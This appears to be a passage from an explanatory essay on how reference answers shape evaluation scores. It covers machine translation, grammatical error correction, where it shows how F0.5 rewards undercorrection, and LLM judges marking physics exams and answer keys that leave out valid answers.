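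| Language pair (2024) | Rank of the human reference | Its penalty | Best system | Its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 1.96 and 2.23 | Dubformer | 1.69 |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 0.55 | GPT-4 | 0.12 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 1.38 | Claude 3.5 | 1.25 |

Some of the margins are small. In Japanese to Chinese, the best system leads the reference by one minor error in about eight segments, and 14 systems have more chances to come out ahead than one reference does. The reference's eighth place in Spanish is harder to attribute to chance. These systems are two years old and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the reference would probably rank even lower today.

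When the reference was the best translation available, an output that differed from it was more likely to be worse, but this is no longer true. BLEU gives the Spanish reference a perfect score against itself and can only lower the score of GPT-4's translation where the two differ, even where GPT-4's version is better. A developer who trusts this score would prefer a system that imitates the weaker translation. Annotators also found outright errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair.

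It is less clear how much a weaker reference lowers a good translation's score under today's metrics. Kim and colleagues took the two English-to-German references of 2024, treated one as an output and scored it against the other. They used only the 288 segments in which annotators had found no error in the output. The reference was also error-free in 73 of these and had errors in the other 215. The error-free translations scored lower when the reference had an error, with chrF falling from 59.9 to 52.2 and xCOMET from 0.961 to 0.910. But CometKiwi, which does not use the reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references were probably harder to translate and judge, so the reference errors may not have caused the drop in the other two metrics.

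Kim and colleagues recommend reporting a reference-free score beside the reference-based one, because a gap between the two can reveal a reference problem with no extra effort. The gap detected references with untranslated passages or the wrong sentence fairly well, but with xCOMET it did no better than chance when the reference only had a name wrong.

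## Grammar correction: how many right answers a sentence has

A system for grammatical error correction takes a sentence, usually by someone learning the language, and returns a corrected version. A sentence can have several correct versions, although one might expect far fewer than in translation because most of the words should stay the same. A common test set, made up of essays by students at the National University of Singapore, includes the sentence "This is especially to people who are overseas." One annotator corrected it to "This is especially true for people who are overseas" and another to "This is especially relevant to people who are overseas". "This is especially important for people who are overseas" and "This matters especially to people who are overseas" would also be correct. A grader with the two annotators' references recognizes only two of these four corrections.

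In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) estimated how many valid corrections ungrammatical sentences have. They argued that scoring against only a few of these corrections encourages developers to build systems that leave errors uncorrected.

### Fifty corrections of one sentence

Choshen and Abend took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the student essays and collected 50 corrections of each from native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They told the workers to correct only where necessary and not to improve the style. They chose short sentences because each independent error multiplies the number of valid corrections, just as each choice of wording multiplies the number of valid translations.

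One of the sentences that drew the most varied answers was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." The 50 answers include 44 different sentences. Four workers wrote "the same possibilities of having such a disease", the most common choice. Others wrote "the same risk of having the disease" or "Relatives may also be more prone to similar diseases". A few answers are wrong, such as one with "may have be prone to". Two answers picked at random would be identical less than 1% of the time.

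Fifty answers cannot list every valid correction, so Choshen and Abend had to estimate how many the workers had not written. The clue is repetition. If most answers occur only once, the sample has hardly begun to exhaust the possibilities. By a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out, the share of answers that occur once estimates the chance that the next answer will be new. For the sentence about relatives, that share is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Choshen and Abend used a more elaborate method, an algorithm called UnseenEst, which its developers had tested on estimating how many variants of a gene exist, including undiscovered ones. From the number of answers that occur once, twice and so on, it estimates how many corrections people would write 10% of the time, 1% of the time, and less often. The averages per sentence were:

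| How often people write the correction | Number of such corrections | Their share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of the time | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| At least 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any frequency | 1,351.24 | 100% |

A typical short sentence therefore has one or two popular corrections and more than a thousand rare ones, and the rare ones together make up a quarter of what people write. The total of 1,351 is the least certain number here, because 50 answers are enough to show that there are many rare corrections but provide little evidence of whether there are one thousand or five thousand. The shares in the upper rows are more reliable and matter more for grading.

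Rare corrections might be mistakes. To check this, Choshen and Abend had three annotators judge whether corrections were valid, and the annotators accepted even the rarest ones 78% of the time. Discarding the other 22% would still leave about a thousand corrections per sentence.

Text simplification, which rewrites a sentence in plainer language, has even more valid answers per sentence. Choshen and Abend estimated 2,636 valid simplifications per sentence from 2,500 rewrites of 47 sentences. Simplifications that people write at least 1% of the time account for only 14% of answers, compared with 58% in grammar correction.

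### The score of a perfect system

Choshen and Abend tested the measures by imagining a system that always returns a valid correction, choosing each possible one as often as people do. Such a system should get a perfect score, so any shortfall comes from the measure.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of outputs that exactly match a reference. Suppose people write correction $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the grader has $M$ references, each from a random person. The perfect system's expected accuracy on a sentence is

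$$\sum_i p_i\left(1-(1-p_i)^M\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that the system writes correction $i$, and the second is the chance that at least one reference matches it. The sum is the coverage of the references, which weights each valid correction by how often people write it.

With 20 references, Choshen and Abend put the perfect system's accuracy at around 0.5, and each further reference added only about 0.004. Putting the averages from the table above into the formula, as if all sentences were alike, gives a rough picture of the whole curve:

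| References per sentence | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate accuracy of a perfect system | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The figure for one reference is a minimum, because sentences with one dominant correction raise the average. The curve agrees well with the published result at 20 references. It flattens because the first few references capture the popular corrections and later ones rarely match what a system writes. Even with a hundred references, a perfect system would be marked wrong on more than a third of sentences. Most test sets have one reference per sentence, while the student essays have two, plus eight that other researchers added later. A looser version of accuracy, which only checks that the system changed the same words as the reference, gave 0.54 with ten references.

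Developers more often report $F_{0.5}$, which gives partial credit for each edit. If a system makes $s$ edits to a sentence, the reference makes $g$, and $m$ of them match, then

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,m}{s + 0.25\,g}$$

This is a weighted average of precision ($m/s$) and recall ($m/g$) that favours precision, because a wrong correction is likely to harm a learner more than a missed error. Choshen and Abend estimated that a perfect system would score 0.42 with two references. GLEU, an adaptation of BLEU to grammar correction, gave results about 2% higher.

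To compensate for such low scores, Christopher Bryant and Hwee Tou Ng proposed in 2015 to divide a system's score by the score of a human corrector. Choshen and Abend showed why this fails. Of the 15 systems they examined, two scored above 0.42, so rescaling would give them more than a perfect score. Those two scored so high by making few changes, mostly to errors with only one or two possible fixes. Dividing every score by the same number cannot remove the advantage of choosing which errors to correct.

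The usual measure for text simplification is SARI, which compares the words a system keeps, adds and deletes with those in the references. A perfect system scored about 0.45, regardless of the number of references. SARI combines the references instead of using the closest one, so even an output identical to one of them can score below the maximum.

### When leaving an error alone pays

An example in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?* (Rozovskaya and Roth, 2021) shows the incentive. A learner wrote that "the settings are very reallistic and the actors had a great performance". The reference corrects the spelling and changes "had" to "gave". One system corrects the spelling and writes "the actors performed very well", which is also valid. Even if the rewritten phrase counts as a single edit, only one of the system's two edits matches the reference, so its $F_{0.5}$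 is 0.5. A system that corrected the spelling and left the second error alone would score 0.83.

Choshen and Abend turned this into a general condition. Suppose a system finds a phrase that it considers wrong. Let $p_{detect}$ be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, $p_{correct}$ the probability that the system can produce a valid correction, and $p_{coverage}$ the probability that a valid correction is among the references. If the system changes the phrase, it earns credit only when its correction is valid and a reference contains it. If it leaves the phrase alone, it earns credit when the phrase was right all along. Leaving it alone is the better bet when

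$$p_{correct}\cdot p_{coverage} < 1 - p_{detect}$$

Take a system that is 80% sure a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of correcting it validly. Leaving the phrase alone earns 0.20 on average. The expected credit for correcting it depends on coverage:

| Type of error | Coverage | Credit for correcting | Credit with a penalty of 0.5 for each miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb, many possible replacements | 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
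| Missing article, few possible fixes | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Any error, if every valid correction is a reference | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The system should correct the phrase with full coverage, since 0.60 is three times 0.20, but leave the verb alone when coverage is 0.3. The last column adds a penalty for edits that match no reference, as measures that favour precision do. With this penalty, a system certain that the verb is wrong and that its replacement is valid would still lose 0.05 on average by correcting it ($0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.5$).

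$F_{0.5}$ leads to a similar rule, though it has no fixed penalty. One more edit adds 1 to the denominator and, if it matches the reference, 1.25 to the numerator. The edit therefore raises the score on average only if its chance of matching is more than 0.8 times the current score. For a system scoring 0.5, any edit with less than a 40% chance of matching lowers the score on average. If an error has three equally common corrections and the grader has one reference, even a correction that is certain to be valid has only a 33% chance of matching.

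### Did systems correct too little?

The 15 systems, 12 from a 2014 competition and three stronger ones from 2016, corrected much less than people did. In the student essays, one annotator changed six words in 36 sentences, while no system changed six words in more than five. Ten systems returned the sentence about people overseas unchanged, and none supplied the missing word.

The pattern across error types also fits the argument. For each type, Choshen and Abend divided the average number of edits the systems made by the number in the references. The ratio was 0.96 for singular and plural nouns and 0.67 for articles and other determiners, which offer few choices. It was 0.28 for replacing one noun with another and 0.15 for verbs. Punctuation, at 0.20, did not fit the pattern. The ratio includes both valid and invalid edits, and it was not higher for more common error types.

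None of this proves that the score caused the caution, because choosing the right verb is also harder than adding an article. Choshen and Abend concede that low coverage may only perpetuate the caution. For their most direct evidence, they took one system's 100 most probable outputs for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against a varying number of references. With more references, the chosen outputs changed more words. The system could therefore already produce fuller corrections, but they scored lower when there were few references. They found the same in simplification, where one system's chosen outputs left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight. These experiments imitate tuning without retraining any system, so they show which outputs the score favours but not how much it shaped the systems.

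Rozovskaya and Roth, who had built one of the two systems that beat the perfect score, later qualified the finding. They took 100 sentences from each of four data sets, two in English and two in Russian, and looked at outputs ranked first, second, fifth and tenth by newer neural systems. Annotators then corrected each output, making as few changes as possible, which gave a valid reference close to that output. On one of the English sets, the results were:

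| Rank of output | Edits by the system | $F_{0.5}$, ordinary reference | $F_{0.5}$, reference made from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 125 | 58.4 | 77.8 |
| 2nd | 180 | 48.4 | 82.5 |
| 5th | 200 | 40.3 | 76.4 |
| 10th | 220 | 34.9 | 71.3 |

The ordinary reference had 202 edits, so only the top output clearly corrected too little. Rozovskaya and Roth presented this as contrary to Choshen and Abend's claim. But users see only the top output, and the second output, with 55 more edits, was at least as good when the annotators started from it. It scored 10 points lower against the ordinary reference. The scores in the last column are probably somewhat too high, because a person editing a finished sentence may leave a doubtful phrase unchanged.

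### Language models that rewrite too much for the reference

Language models, by contrast, tend to rewrite whole sentences unless told otherwise, so they can be used to test the measurement argument in a way Choshen and Abend could not have done in 2018. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) had three native speakers of English rank different corrections of the same student essays. The corrections came from experts and from 12 systems, including GPT-3.5. One set of expert corrections made only minimal edits, while another rewrote the sentences to sound fluent. The raters ranked the fluent rewrites first and GPT-3.5 second.

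Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, compared that human ranking with the one from ERRANT, a standard tool that extracts edits and computes $F_{0.5}$. Among 14 sets of corrections, five ranked as follows:

| Corrections | Rank by people, judging edits | Rank by ERRANT |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, fluent rewrites | 1 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 12 |
| Experts, minimal edits | 5 | 13 |
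| Riken-Tohoku (2019 system) | 6 | 1 |
| UEDIN-MS (2019 system) | 8 | 2 |

Choshen and Abend warned that the usual check on a measure, its correlation with human ratings, would not reveal this fault. If all the systems in the comparison correct too little, a measure that favors cautious systems can still rank them correctly. Kobayashi and colleagues' results fit this warning. The correlation between ERRANT and human ratings was 0.70 without GPT-3.5 and the fluent rewrites, and −0.50 with them. Two extreme points can change a correlation a lot when there are so few systems, but the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extremes, also fell, from 0.67 to 0.05.

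Kobayashi and colleagues added 11 minimal-edit references and three fluent ones per sentence, but ERRANT's correlation rose only from −0.50 to −0.46. GLEU, which compares runs of words, improved more, from −0.04 to 0.28. Paraphrased references had helped BLEU more in translation, but edits extracted from one free rewrite of a sentence seldom match those from another. Two reference-free metrics, SOME and IMPARA, had correlations of 0.93.

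Another remedy keeps the references but stops treating every unmatched edit as an error. *JELV* (2025) trains a classifier to identify which unmatched edits are valid and corrects the score accordingly. In Ryu and colleagues' comparison, JELV's correlation with human ratings of edits was 0.95 with the fluent corrections included. Choshen and Abend's conclusion about the number of references still holds, but a trained classifier can make up for much of what the missing references would have covered.

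Recent language models also lose credit for valid corrections. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, trained GPT-4o on corrected learner essays and examined 1,730 corrections that differed from the reference. The judges preferred the model's version in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, and rated the two equal in 38.2%. Two LLMs judged most cases, and people decided only those where the LLMs disagreed, so the result depends partly on LLM judgments of another LLM's work. Performance still varied by type of error, as the trained model corrected 96% of spelling errors and 85% of subject-verb agreement errors, but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns. Labib and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging meaning in context. Since a correction counts only if it matches the reference, some of the other 59% are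 probably valid nouns that the annotator did not choose.

### Training a language model to correct less

Researchers call the language models' habit "overcorrection" and have developed several ways to suppress it. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tests prompts and sending several sentences at once. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) generates several corrections of a sentence and decides by vote which edits to keep. Voting should be more likely to keep an edit when the error has one obvious fix than when a word is badly chosen, because several valid replacements can split the vote.

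Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, went further and trained a model to hold back. They first trained Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on sentences with errors, and then on sentences that needed no correction. In this last stage, they write, the model "only learns to not apply corrections to texts". They controlled the strength of the lesson through the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. On the development data, for three of the seven settings they tried, the results were:

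| Strength of the last stage | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ | GLEU on a test of fluent correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 65.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| Medium (best $F_{0.5}$) | 73.5 | 50.1 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| Strong | 78.9 | 31.8 | 60.9 | 52.9 |

The version with the best $F_{0.5}$ made 50% of the reference's corrections, while the weakest setting made 58%. Selecting a model by this score therefore meant selecting one that corrects less, as Choshen and Abend's condition predicts. This also resembles narrowing, though Staruch and colleagues did not measure how varied the outputs were.

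Such a model can still suit a learner who wants to know which words are wrong, because a polished sentence can hide where the errors were. The developers of $F_{0.5}$ benchmarks also favour precision deliberately. Staruch and colleagues acknowledge that their tuning might count as overfitting to one test and measure, but argue that a user may want exactly that style. Kobayashi and colleagues let their raters decide what makes a whole sentence good, so the raters' preference for fluent rewrites does not settle what a learner needs. But these arguments do not justify how ERRANT ranked the experts' minimal edits, which followed the same principle as the references but came 13th of 14, when people ranked them fifth.

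## Exam marking: language models with the official solution in hand

Most physics exam questions have far fewer right answers than a faulty sentence has corrections. The official solution is usually a number, a short derivation or a brief explanation, so a single reference should work better here than in translation or grammar correction. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with work from Durham University, British school exams and textbooks. Giving LLM judges the official solution made them more accurate overall, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. They still rejected some right answers, perhaps slightly more than they did without it.

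The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Yeadon and colleagues also averaged their marks into a "committee" mark. The work came in three formats, and people had already marked all of it:

| Format | Amount | Source of the human marks | What the judges received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured questions, university exams | 771 answers | The people who set the questions | No solution |
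| Structured questions, school exams and textbooks | 1,151 answers | Majority of three markers | No solution, the official solution, or a false one |
| Short essays | 55 scripts of five essays | Average of five markers | No guidance, marking guidance, or guidance and marked examples |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 plots | Three markers | A scoring scale from 0 to 5 |

In the "blind" condition, a judge saw the question, the answer and the number of marks available. DeepSeek-V3.2 created the false solutions by altering the official one, for example flipping a sign or moving a decimal point. The marked examples for the essays were five scripts spread across the range of human marks.

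Language models wrote the answers to the structured questions. Durham could not release its students' exam scripts, and it had no student answers to the school and textbook questions because it does not teach that material directly. GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,151 answers to these questions, most of which were worth one or two marks, and the human markers gave 57% of the answers full marks.

### Marks with and without the solution

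Yeadon and colleagues measured error as the gap between a judge's mark and the human mark, divided by the marks available. An error of 0.10 means that the judge was off by a tenth of the marks on average. They also used Spearman's $\rho$, which compares how two markers order the answers. It is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The results on the school and textbook questions were:

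| Judge | Error, blind | Error, solution | Error, false solution | $\rho$, blind | $\rho$, solution | $\rho$, false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
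| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

The official solution lowered every judge's error and brought each judge's ranking closer to the human markers' ranking. The committee's error fell by about a third. The best judge with a solution came close to the human markers, who differed from their own majority by 0.051 on average. The judges also trusted false solutions, which is a separate fault. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports the same fault in judges that check the values AI agents pass to software tools.

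On the university exams, which had no official solutions to give the models, the committee's error was 0.216 and its $\rho$ was 0.696. These questions were longer and worth more marks.

The essays gave a very different result:

| Essay marks | Average error (out of 100) | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, blind | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Committee, with guidance | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Committee, with guidance and marked examples | 3.2 | 0.03 |
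| One human marker against another | 6.8 | 0.05 |

When given marked examples, the judges came closer to the average human mark than the human markers did to each other, but they still could not rank the essays correctly. The examples' marks ranged only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, so a judge that gave every essay about 13 would have had a small error. The human markers did not agree on the order either, so there was no reliable ranking for a judge to match. We can therefore learn little about references from these results.

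For the plots, the judges had no reference, only the scale and the student's notebook up to that point. The three judges that accept images still ranked the plots much as people did, with $\rho$ between 0.84 and 0.91. A good plot has features a judge can check directly, such as labelled axes and correct units, so the judges did not need a reference.

### Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

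To see what kinds of mistakes the solution prevented, Yeadon and colleagues picked out the school and textbook questions on which all five judges gave full marks to an answer that human markers gave zero, or the reverse.

| | Blind | With the official solution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that all five judges gave full marks | 13 | 2 |
| Right answers that all five judges gave zero | 9 | 12 |

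The 13 wrong answers were all short calculations worth one mark, with sensible units and a plausible number. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28 metres long, 8.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres deep. GPT-3.5 answered 4,198,320 newtons, which is the weight of the water alone. The air above the water also presses down, and adding that force gives the official answer of 28 million newtons. Every judge accepted GPT-3.5's answer, though it was nearly seven times too small. A judge with the solution only has to compare two numbers to catch this kind of mistake.

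The right answers that the judges rejected fell into three groups: estimates, answers that differed by rounding or unit conversion, and explanations worded in unexpected ways. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer pitch is than a 100-yard American football field. The official answer was 9.4 yards. GPT-3.5 gave a more precise answer, 9.361 yards, and all five judges scored it zero.

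Another question asked for an estimate of how many books fit in a library with 3,500 square metres of floor, shelves eight high, corridors 1.5 metres wide, and books 25 centimetres tall and 4 centimetres wide. The official answer is 600,000. If the shelves hold books on both sides and are half a metre deep in total, each row takes up 2 metres with its corridor, so the library has room for 1,750 metres of rows. A metre of shelf holds 25 books, so eight shelves on two sides hold 400 per metre of row, for a total of 700,000. Setting aside 15% of the floor for desks and stairs lowers this to 595,000. If the shelves hold books on one side only and are a quarter of a metre deep, the library has 2,000 metres of rows with 200 books per metre, or 400,000 books.

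All three estimates are reasonable, and the question doesn't specify which assumptions to make. A human marker would accept any of them, while a judge that treats 600,000 as the answer would reject two of the three. The solution gives one number and no acceptable range.

This explains why giving the judges the official solution did not fix the false rejections, which were not caused by ignorance of the physics. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the solution may even lead to more rejections, because it gives the judge "a stricter template" for comparing answers.

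The evidence for that last point is thin. The rise from 9 to 12 is three questions out of 1,151, and the instructions also differed. Judges without a solution had to assess scientific correctness, while judges with one also read "Be strict about what earns credit", which could have caused some of the extra rejections.

On the other hand, the counts probably miss some false rejections, because the human markers for these questions also had the reference answer. If they rejected a valid alternative for the same reason as the judges, the study counted this as agreement.

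### When fewer false acceptances outweigh more false rejections

A reference can make a judge more accurate even if it increases false rejections, depending on how many of the answers are right. Let $p$ be the share of right answers, $r$ the probability that the judge rejects a right answer, and $a$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The share of wrong verdicts is

$$p\,r + (1-p)\,a$$

Suppose a reference lowers $a$ by $\Delta a$ and raises $r$ by $\Delta r$. Accuracy then rises if

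$$(1-p)\,\Delta a > p\,\Delta r$$

When half the answers are correct, giving the model the official solution reduces marking errors if the false acceptance rate falls by more than the false rejection rate rises. When 90% are correct, the fall has to be more than nine times the rise, because there are nine correct answers for every wrong one.

The same formula applies to Yeadon and colleagues' errors. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the committee's error was 0.079 without the official solution and 0.084 with it. A judge cannot give more than full marks, so this error is entirely marks withheld from right answers. Given the overall errors of 0.127 and 0.083, the error on the other 499 answers must have fallen from about 0.19 to about 0.08. Nearly all the benefit of the solution came on answers that were wrong or only partly right.

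The study's answers came from GPT-3.5, which got many of them wrong. Keeping the error on each group of answers fixed and changing only the share that is fully right gives:

| Share of answers that are fully right | Committee error, blind | Committee error, with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (the study) | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| 98% | 0.081 | 0.084 |

The official solution stops helping the grader when about 95% of the answers are right. That figure is extrapolated from a rise of 0.005 that could easily be noise, and a stronger model's wrong answers may be harder to spot, which would make the solution more useful. But whatever the exact numbers, as the systems under test improve, a grader has fewer wrong answers to catch, and a larger share of its mistakes are false rejections.

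Marks that are too generous and marks that are too harsh offset each other in an average score. In the two-by-two table above, the blind judges made 22 extreme mistakes, 13 too generous and 9 too harsh, so their total was only 4 answers too high. With the solution they made 14 extreme mistakes, but their total was 10 answers too low. Seeing the solution made the individual marks more accurate but the average on these questions less accurate.

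*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, and most of the grader's errors were wrongful rejections. It rejected answers that the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted ones they rejected in 0.9%, so it scored GPT-4o at 62.1%, while the raters scored it at 72.0%. Some of the disputed answers were factually consistent but less specific than the grader required.

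### Questions that the judge cannot answer

The benefit of a reference also depends on how much the judge knows. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, and corrected the answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three experts marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then served as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

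The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows three judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
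| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. With one, they agreed with the experts about as well on those questions as on the others. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one. Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. GPT-4o's own correct answers, once people had checked them, worked nearly as well as human references, with a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69.

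In this study, human references lowered both kinds of error. That differs from the physics results, probably because the experts wrote the questions to have unambiguous answers. Krumdick and colleagues also left out the 14% of cases in which the annotators reached no consensus or were mostly unsure. These exclusions were reasonable for their purpose, but they would remove many cases where a valid alternative could lose marks.

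The judges in that study are now old, but newer work has found similar results. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one changed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts, though that figure comes from the most extreme setting and doesn't measure the typical effect. Most of the changes agreed with human annotators, who had marked a subset of the answers.

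A judge that can work out the answer itself has less to gain from the official solution. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with two DeepSeek models on the school and textbook questions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before marking, its error was 0.108 blind and 0.066 with the solution. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had an error of 0.103 blind and 0.125 with the solution. The solution therefore made the reasoning model less accurate, although the paper says it improved accuracy in both tests. They suggest that the model's extra reasoning went into comparing the answer with the solution. This result comes from one model, but many current judges reason in the same way.

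References also lose their value when a task has many good outputs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer but harmed them on news summaries. When the judge saw the article, a larger share of its complaints about a summary pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. With only the reference summary, the judge did no better than with neither text. An article can support many accurate summaries, and a judge can easily mistake a detail missing from the reference for an error.

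### Answer keys that leave out valid answers

Even short factual questions can have incomplete answer keys. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of the features of English and Kiswahili that teachers need to know to teach young children to read. One short-answer question asks for the Kiswahili term for the negated form of a verb, and the expected answer is "ukanusho". Three LLM judges mark each short answer by majority vote. Their prompt allows differences in capital letters, hyphens and spaces, but no synonyms or paraphrases.

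While developing the benchmark, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models gave the same "wrong" answer to some questions. It was a valid synonym missing from the list of accepted answers. Language models had written the Kiswahili questions and their answer keys, which two experts then reviewed. The first, a specialist in teaching, corrected nine questions and dropped twelve. The second, a native speaker, edited 10 of 138 questions, mainly to add valid answers.

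Using three judges does not reveal such gaps. All three gave the same verdict on 97.0% of the short answers in Kiswahili, which shows that they applied the key consistently. But they all used the same one, so they would also have agreed in rejecting a correct synonym missing from it.

Leaving correct answers out of the key can lower a score considerably. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) used 1,832 real search questions, 58.5% of which are ambiguous. For example, the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" could be Merry Clayton, who sang on the recording, or Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% when the key held one randomly chosen answer and 75.6% when the judge accepted any of the answers. The single-answer key therefore rejected about 22% of the answers that the judge accepted with the full set.

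Baan and colleagues defend the narrow key for their purpose, because a person who asks an ambiguous question often has one meaning in mind. A model that answers a different meaning has not helped, and it could have asked what the person meant. The narrow key is therefore a better measure of whether the model gave the user what they wanted, though the wide key is a better measure of what the model knows.

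A rule-based checker can reject right answers for their format even when the key is complete, as the mathematics checkers did. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) tested a common method in which a program looks for the answer after the words "Final answer:" and compares it with the key. Across 36 models and 15 tasks, this method made many models look worse than they were. It lowered the measured accuracy of Llama-3 70B on open-ended mathematics by 30.4 percentage points, almost entirely because the program could not find the answer in the output. Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places on multiple-choice questions. On one mathematics benchmark, the program's verdicts matched the correct ones 73.3% of the time, while those of Gemma-3 12B, an LLM judge with the same key, matched 94.1% of the time. The verdicts treated as correct came from another LLM, which agreed with human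 annotators on 97.5% of a sample.

### Making the key wider

The simplest fix is to store a list of accepted answers for each question. The experience of Lelièvre and colleagues suggests an easy way to extend the list, which is to collect missing answers that several models give and have an expert check them. The check is essential because several models can make the same mistake. This method finds the common alternatives, as the first few references do in grammar correction, but will miss a valid answer that only one model gives.

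Numerical answers need a stated tolerance, and the physics questions show that no single tolerance works for all of them. The table shows which answers from the study would be accepted, and whether the library estimate above would be, under three possible rules, which accept answers within 1%, 5%, or a factor of two of the official one.

| Answer | Official answer | Correct? | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within a factor of two |
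|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length difference, 9.361 yards | 9.4 yards | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Force from a cork, 5,882 newtons | 5,760 newtons | No | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Evaporated water, 2.76 kg | 2.59 kg | No | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Force on the pool, 4.2 million newtons | 28 million newtons | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Library, 700,000 books | 600,000 books | Reasonable | Reject | Reject | Accept |

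The 1% rule is right for the four calculations but rejects a sound estimate, while a factor of two accepts the estimate and also two wrong calculations. The examiner knows whether a question asks for a calculation or an estimate, so the key should give a tolerance beside the number. A tolerance also cannot detect bad reasoning that leads to a nearby number. The cork answer is only 2% from the official figure, but Yeadon and colleagues counted it as wrong because it used the wrong area. All five judges accepted it, even when they had the official solution.

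Explanations need instructions on what the judge should count as equivalent. A general instruction is probably too weak. Yeadon and colleagues told judges to credit an alternative correct method "if it is clearly correct", but the judges still unanimously rejected 12 correct answers. They also told the judges to be strict and to compare the answer with the solution, which may have counteracted that instruction. The instruction was also about methods, while many of the rejected answers differed in rounding or wording.

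*Judging the Judges* (2024) gave its human annotators more specific rules, which would also suit an LLM judge. An answer is correct if it means the same as any reference answer. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" is incorrect because it is too vague, while "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the extra detail is not wrong. Politeness and wordiness do not count against an answer. Annotators who were unsure could mark an answer "maybe correct" for review, an option that most judge prompts lack.

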